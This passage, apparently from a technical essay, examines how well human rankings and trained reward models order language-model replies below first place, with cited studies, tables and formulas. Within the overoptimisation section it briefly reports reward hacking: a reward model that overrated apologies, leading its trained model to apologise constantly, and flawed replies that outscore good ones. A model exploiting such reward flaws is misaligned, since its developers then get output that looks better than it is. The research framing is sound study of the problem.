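Yan and Yoo show that the same shrinkage can occur when nobody is careless. In one of their examples, every person has a consistent ranking of three options, but the random part of people's tastes follows a uniform distribution instead of the one that the model assumes. The estimated value of the best option relative to the worst falls from 2.21 with first choices alone to 1.85 with full rankings. Their figures also show how well each fit predicts fallbacks:

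| | True share | Fitted to first choices | Fitted to full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 as first choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Option 2 as first choice | 26.0% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Option 3 as first choice | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| Preferring option 2 to option 3 | 71.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% |
| Option 1's supporters who take option 2 next | 68.8% | 78.1% | 70.7% |

The fit to first choices reproduces those choices exactly but overestimates option 2 as a fallback by 6 to 9 percentage points. The fit to full rankings is slightly off on first choices but within 2 points on fallbacks. The lower places in a ranking can therefore still be useful even when the estimates are smaller. In this example, a developer who chose the kind of data that best predicted first choices would choose the worse kind for predicting fallbacks.

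The two explanations call for different remedies, and the shrinkage alone doesn't show which is right. Asking some raters to rank the same list twice would help. If they often swap items in the lower places but not the upper ones, carelessness is at least part of the cause.

### Ranking a list and choosing again

Even an accurate ranking may differ from what people choose after an option is removed, because raters pick their second choice while their favourite is still available. In the beer experiment described earlier, 79% of the people who lost the best beer switched to the similar one, although fixed rankings implied only 54%. A ranking collected in advance might have predicted a share closer to 54%.

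Yan and Yoo distinguish two ways of understanding a ranking. If it reveals an order that the person already has, a developer can apply it to any smaller menu. But she may instead construct it through a series of separate choices, and may decide differently at each stage. The developer then needs evidence that choosing the next-best option from a list is like choosing again when the best one has gone.

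Arjun Seshadri, Stephen Ragain and Johan Ugander took the idea of a series of choices further in 2020. In their model, people still build a ranking by picking the best remaining option, but each option's score changes with the other options that remain:

$$P(j \text{ next} \mid M) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{k \in M \setminus j} u_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{i \in M} \exp\left(\sum_{k \in M \setminus i} u_{ik}\right)}$$

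In this model, $M$ is the set of options still to be ranked, and $u_{jk}$ is the effect of option $k$'s presence on option $j$'s score. Unlike the Plackett-Luce model, it lets the odds between two remaining options depend on which options the person has already picked. It fitted real rankings, including election ballots and race results, better than Plackett-Luce did.

With three replies, the formula is flexible enough to match any mixture of rankings as closely as desired. In the example with two short replies, it would give replies 1, 2 and 3 their true first-choice shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and predict that almost everyone who picks reply 1 first picks reply 2 next. That is the right fallback for people who have lost reply 1. The whole group splits 60 to 40 between replies 2 and 3, which differs from this prediction because only people who picked reply 1 first make their second choice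 between those two.

Developers have been slow to collect this kind of data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say that current methods are limited to pairwise or binary feedback, and that Plackett-Luce methods and partial rankings remain underexplored. Their claim about current methods is slightly too strong, since EM-DPO accepts menus of any size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that infer rater types as a growing area of DPO research, but the best results for EM-DPO with menus of three come from simulated raters.

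Collecting second choices needn't take much extra work, because a judge who picks the best of 16 replies has already read all of them and has only one more decision to make. Top-two rankings avoid the noisiest positions in a full ranking and show directly what the supporters of each reply would want next, as long as removing a reply doesn't change their preferences. But the second choices would be divided among many first-choice replies. If 5 of 100 raters pick a reply first, only five second choices show what its supporters want next, so a developer would need many more raters or a model that combines evidence from similar replies.

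## How well trained reward models order replies below the top

Raters' judgements limit what a reward model can learn, even with perfect training. Trained reward models also make their own mistakes, and few researchers have measured those mistakes in how the models order replies below first place.

### A test of second place

The most direct test is in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a small chat model, Llama 2, write 256 replies to each of 100 prompts from a public set of requests for help. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 10, and ten reward models scored the same replies. The researchers then looked up where each reward model's first- and second-ranked replies stood in GPT-4's order.

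They used two measures common in search engine research. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives 1/k points to a pick that GPT-4 ranks kth. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives it 1/log₂(1 + k), which falls more slowly. A reply that GPT-4 ranks fourth scores 0.25 on MRR and 0.43 on NDCG. A perfect reward model would score 1 on both measures for its first pick, and 0.725 on MRR and 0.797 on NDCG for its second. Those second-pick scores imply that GPT-4 had a tie for first place on 45 of the prompts. A reply picked at random would score about 0.02 on MRR and 0.16 on NDCG.

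| Reward model | First pick, NDCG | Second pick, NDCG | First pick, MRR | Second pick, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.289 (1st) | 0.270 (1st) | 0.138 (1st) | 0.124 (1st) |
| RMEns-3x7B | 0.269 (2nd) | 0.219 (6th) | 0.122 (2nd) | 0.072 (6th) |
| RMv1-7B | 0.265 (3rd) | 0.233 (4th) | 0.121 (3rd) | 0.087 (4th) |
| RMv3-7B | 0.257 (4th) | 0.224 (5th) | 0.106 (4th) | 0.078 (5th) |
| RMv2-7B | 0.229 (5th) | 0.238 (3rd) | 0.080 (5th) | 0.088 (3rd) |
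| Pythia-1.4B | 0.204 (6th) | 0.187 (8th) | 0.058 (6th) | 0.042 (8th) |
| RM5H-7B | 0.200 (7th) | 0.239 (2nd) | 0.051 (9th) | 0.094 (2nd) |
| Deberta-0.3B | 0.200 (8th) | 0.215 (7th) | 0.055 (7th) | 0.069 (7th) |
| Ziya-7B | 0.193 (9th) | 0.171 (10th) | 0.053 (8th) | 0.026 (10th) |
| RAFT-3B | 0.190 (10th) | 0.175 (9th) | 0.047 (10th) | 0.032 (9th) |

RMEns, which averages the scores of RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3, falls from 2nd to 6th. RM5H, a single network that averages five outputs, rises from 7th to 2nd on NDCG and from 9th to 2nd on MRR.

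Much of this reshuffling could be chance. If a model picks GPT-4's favourite instead of a middling reply on one prompt, its MRR rises by about 0.01, so two prompts are enough to separate 2nd place from 6th among the second picks. The models that moved most are also closely related, because Chen's team trained all five models whose names begin with RM on the same data.

The second picks of Starling-7B, the best model, score only about as well as a method that finds GPT-4's favourite reply on 10 prompts out of 100 and chooses at random on the rest. Ziya-7B's second picks score barely better than random. However, both measures give little credit to replies outside GPT-4's top few. On MRR, GPT-4's 60th choice scores 0.017 and its 200th scores 0.005. A low score therefore means that a model's second picks are rarely among GPT-4's favourites, but they may still be decent replies.

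Chen and colleagues conclude that a measure based on one reply per prompt is too unstable for judging reward models. They propose averaging over the top fraction η of replies instead:

$$\text{RETA}(\eta) = \frac{\text{average GPT-4 score of the reward model's top fraction } \eta}{\text{average GPT-4 score of all replies}}$$

With η at 1/4, the score averages over 64 replies per prompt, so one lucky or unlucky pick has little effect. The ten models score between 1.03 and 1.06, and a perfect model would score 1.18. These scores agree well with how often the top 64 replies beat GPT-4's answers, though partly because both measures use the same top replies.

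Averaging over 64 replies is a sensible way to compare reward models, but a system that needs a fallback uses only one reply. The average can't show whether the second-ranked reply is better or worse than the tenth. Finding that out requires testing individual ranks on more prompts, and halving the noise takes about four times as many.

### What the usual tests measure

Most tests report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better reply the higher score. On all pairs of the same 256 replies, Ziya-7B was right 72.0% of the time and RMv2 71.6%, yet RMv2's second picks scored more than three times as high on MRR. Pairwise accuracy can miss such differences because few pairs compare top replies with each other. Only 120 of the 32,640 pairs among 256 replies are between two of the best 16, so a model could reverse the order of those 16 and lose less than half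 a percentage point of accuracy.

The pairs that decide second place are also harder to order than average. Suppose reply quality is normally distributed and the reward model adds independent normal errors with the same spread. The model then orders 75% of random pairs correctly. Among 16 replies, the second-best and third-best are on average only a quarter as far apart in quality as two random replies, and the model orders them correctly about 58% of the time.

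Accuracy also depends on where the test replies come from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can be misleading when the test replies differ from those the developer's own language model writes.

Best-of-n accuracy is closer to actual use, but it measures only whether the top-scored reply is right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind, with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one right reply above three wrong ones. The best model, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%, and *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still gave 84% as the top result in June 2026. The test doesn't record which of the three wrong replies is the least bad, so it can't measure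 how well a model orders them once the right one is removed.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes the choice harder with four replies that differ in style rather than quality. One might be terse and formal and another long and casual, and the prompt describes a situation that suits only one of the four. The best of 24 models picked the right reply 49.3% of the time, and the highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%. The Skywork model that led *RewardBench 2* with 84% scored only about 47% on *RMGAP*, so its ability to find the best of four replies depends heavily on how the replies differ.

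One small part of *RewardBench 2* tests fallbacks. It has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one. If it does, a system can keep removing the top answer and the next one will be right until no right answers are left. Viswanathan and colleagues ran four reward models on these prompts. An older Skywork model passed on 99% of them, and the weakest model, ArmoRM, passed on 69%. A good reward model can therefore provide reliable fallbacks for simple factual questions.

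### Tests of the whole order

A few newer tests check the order of all the replies. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected research reports written by AI systems and put reports of similar length into groups of two, three or four. AI judges had scored the reports against criteria written for each task, and reviewers who had PhDs or were studying for one removed groups where they completely disagreed with the AI judges.

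The results for threes can be turned into a test of fallbacks. A model that orders three reports correctly must have the top one right, so dividing one success rate by the other shows how often the remaining two are in the right order when the top one is right:

| Model | Top report right | Whole order right | Remaining two in order, when the top is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 70% | 77% |
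| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 85% | 67% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 47% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 70% | 54% | 77% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 67% | 48% | 72% |
| FsfairX reward model | 49% | 30% | 60% |

The first three models are general language models prompted to act as judges, and the others are dedicated reward models. Guessing would give 50% in the last column. All but the weakest model choose the right fallback about three times in four, including GPT-4.1, which often gets the top report wrong. These figures may be a little too high, because groups with an obvious winner may also be easier to order below the top. Gemini found the best of four reports 81% of the time but got the whole order right only 31% of the time, though there were only 33 groups of four.

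Dedicated reward models did much worse on *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges' ability to rank replies by how well they follow detailed instructions. Each of its 842 instructions has about seven replies, all from one language model, as in best-of-n. One reply counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. The score is Kendall's correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. People scored 0.755 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.609, but every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.2 means only 60% of pairs are in the right order. The judges also did worse when the replies were better, which matters for fallbacks because the runners-up among many replies are usually good.

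Kendall's correlation isn't designed to measure second place. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) notes that it treats all swaps equally, so exchanging the second and third replies lowers the correlation no more than exchanging the last two. *LongRM* (2025) instead counts how many replies in a set of two to four are in exactly the right place. Researchers who have a full ranking could easily report accuracy for each place.

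Rewording a prompt can also change how a model orders the replies. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice, the best dedicated reward model kept all four replies in the same order 58% of the time. A much larger general model, asked to write out the full ranking, did so 16% of the time. Two models trained with DPO were about as stable as the best reward models, but they ordered only 54% to 55% of pairs correctly.

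### Too few comparisons between good replies

Few training examples teach reward models how to order the runners-up. If a developer draws two of 16 replies at random, both are among the best four only 5% of the time. Pairs that each include a judge's favourite, as described earlier, never compare the runners-up with each other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a main reason reward models fail is that they can't tell excellent replies from merely great ones, so they give bad guidance at the top of the range, where developers select most heavily. Collecting more replies from the developer's own language model helps only slowly, because it rarely writes excellent ones. Stronger models can supply excellent examples, but a reward model trained on them may misjudge replies from the developer's model, which look different. The researchers propose comparing great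 and varied replies, writing down what separates them, and scoring new replies against those criteria.

### Small gaps and noisy scores

A reward model gives different scores even to replies that are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The older Skywork model scored these answers as follows:

| Answer | Won a title? | Score |
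|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles together, and Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's, so nothing in the question justifies the score gaps between partners. The gap between Djokovic and Cabal is 14 points, while Sock, a wrong answer, scores only half a point higher than Farah. The order of equally good replies doesn't matter much, but errors of this size can also push a wrong reply above a right one.

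A reward model is more likely to put two replies in the wrong order when the gap between their true values is small relative to the noise in its scores. If each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the model misorders two replies 8% of the time when their true values differ by 2, and 36% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

The researchers suggest grouping replies whose scores are too close to distinguish. They score each reply several times while randomly switching off small parts of the network, use the variation to estimate the noise, and give every reply in a group the same score. Training language models on the grouped scores often improved them and never made them significantly worse. The method is less suitable for choosing fallbacks, because it sometimes puts right and wrong replies in the same group. On the prompts with several right answers, the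 older Skywork model scored every right answer above every wrong one 99% of the time before grouping and 75% after. A developer could instead keep the original scores, use the groups only to identify near-ties, and settle those by another criterion, such as choosing the reply least like the one a fact-check has just blocked.

### When the top score is a mistake

Noise can affect any pair, but choosing the highest score among many replies also selects for replies that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *overoptimisation*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give apologies high scores. The language model trained on it then apologised constantly. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long, methodical answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of replies, although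 it was wrong and ignored the required format.

If such mistakes are rare, the second-ranked reply can be better than the first. Suppose a system samples 16 replies, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the reward model overrates. Flawed replies are worth 2 but always score above the others. The reward model orders the rest correctly, and the best two are worth 10 and 9.

| Flawed replies among the 16 | Chance | Value of the top reply | Value of the second reply |
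|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 10 | 9 |
| One | 37% | 2 | 10 |
| Two or more | 19% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 8.0 |

The top reply is better on average than the second only if fewer than 1 reply in 129 is flawed. But taking the second reply doesn't always solve the problem. With 64 samples, at least two replies are flawed 84% of the time, and the average value of the second reply falls to 3.3.

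Developers can check for this without collecting new data if they know how quality changes with n. Let V_n be the average quality of the top-scored of n replies, and W_n that of the second. Now delete one of the n replies at random. There is a 1 in n chance that it was the top one, in which case the second takes its place, and otherwise the top reply stays the same. The n − 1 replies left are an ordinary random sample, so

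$$V_{n-1} = \frac{n-1}{n} V_n + \frac{1}{n} W_n$$

and therefore

$$W_n - V_n = n\,(V_{n-1} - V_n)$$

The second reply is better on average exactly when best-of-(n − 1) gives better results than best-of-n.

This relation also follows from formulas in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which studied how common the problem is. The paper tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the four highest-scoring replies were at least as good on average as a random reply. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-2 produced correct programs most often, and best-of-32 did so 5.9 percentage points less often. With three other models, results got worse at every step from n = 1 to n = 32, so their second-ranked program was on average at least as likely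 to work as their top one. One of the three was Starling-7B, which led both of the earlier rankings on requests for help.

Whether overoptimisation occurs depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, sampling more replies never lowers the average quality of the top-scored reply. Quality can fall if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if bad replies have larger errors than good ones. In the worst of their simulations with larger errors on bad replies, the top pick became worse than a random reply. Another simulated model ordered 83% of pairs correctly or nearly so, yet its picks got worse as it chose among more replies. On the real tasks, though, low overall accuracy predicted which models would benefit from choosing among fewer replies almost as well as a measure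 based only on the top four replies.

Chen and colleagues found possible signs of overoptimisation outside code. The second picks of RM5H, RMv2 and Deberta scored higher than their first picks on both measures. For RM5H and Deberta, average quality also fell as the researchers narrowed the selection to the highest-scoring replies. With only 100 prompts, the comparison of single picks is weak evidence, but chance is a less likely explanation for RM5H and Deberta because their quality declined across a range of selected fractions.

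### Raters who miss a swapped label

Errors in the training labels can also weaken a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their answers were reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why they chose it. Raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One rater chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected one, which contained factual errors.

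This result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors, and that many of their preferences are weak. The same people agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. However, the page showed only one reply, so some raters may have forgotten which text they had picked. The 91% figure also doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong, since nobody swaps labels on purpose in normal data collection.

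AI raters made this mistake less often. When their earlier reasoning was still visible, nine of 15 language models accepted a false statement about their choice at most 1.5% of the time. But when a message argued for the other reply, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time.

Wu tested how incorrect labels affect training by swapping some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, although it reversed the order of 11% of the test pairs. With 30% swapped, its accuracy was still above 61%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

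Accuracy holds up because random swaps weaken a majority without reversing it. If a share p of raters prefers reply A to reply B and a share s of labels is swapped, A wins a share

$$p(1 - s) + (1 - p)s$$

of the recorded comparisons. With 30% of labels swapped, a 75% majority becomes 60%, and the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.41. A 55% majority becomes 52%. The order is the same in both cases, but a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to establish it with the same confidence. Replies that are far apart can survive this, while those competing for second place are often too close.

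Corrupted labels also made best-of-n less useful. Wu sampled up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, selected the reply that each corrupted model scored highest, and rescored it with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of sampling more replies shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared when half the labels were swapped. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with n, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving. That model tended to score longer replies higher, so its fallback would often be another long reply.

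Swapping labels did the most damage when the pairs were close. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed the order of 40% of test pairs in the smaller model, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were swapped at random. Swapping every close label is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, because a rater who guesses on close pairs still gets about half of them right. But raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, and a reward model needs those pairs to learn which of several good replies should come second.
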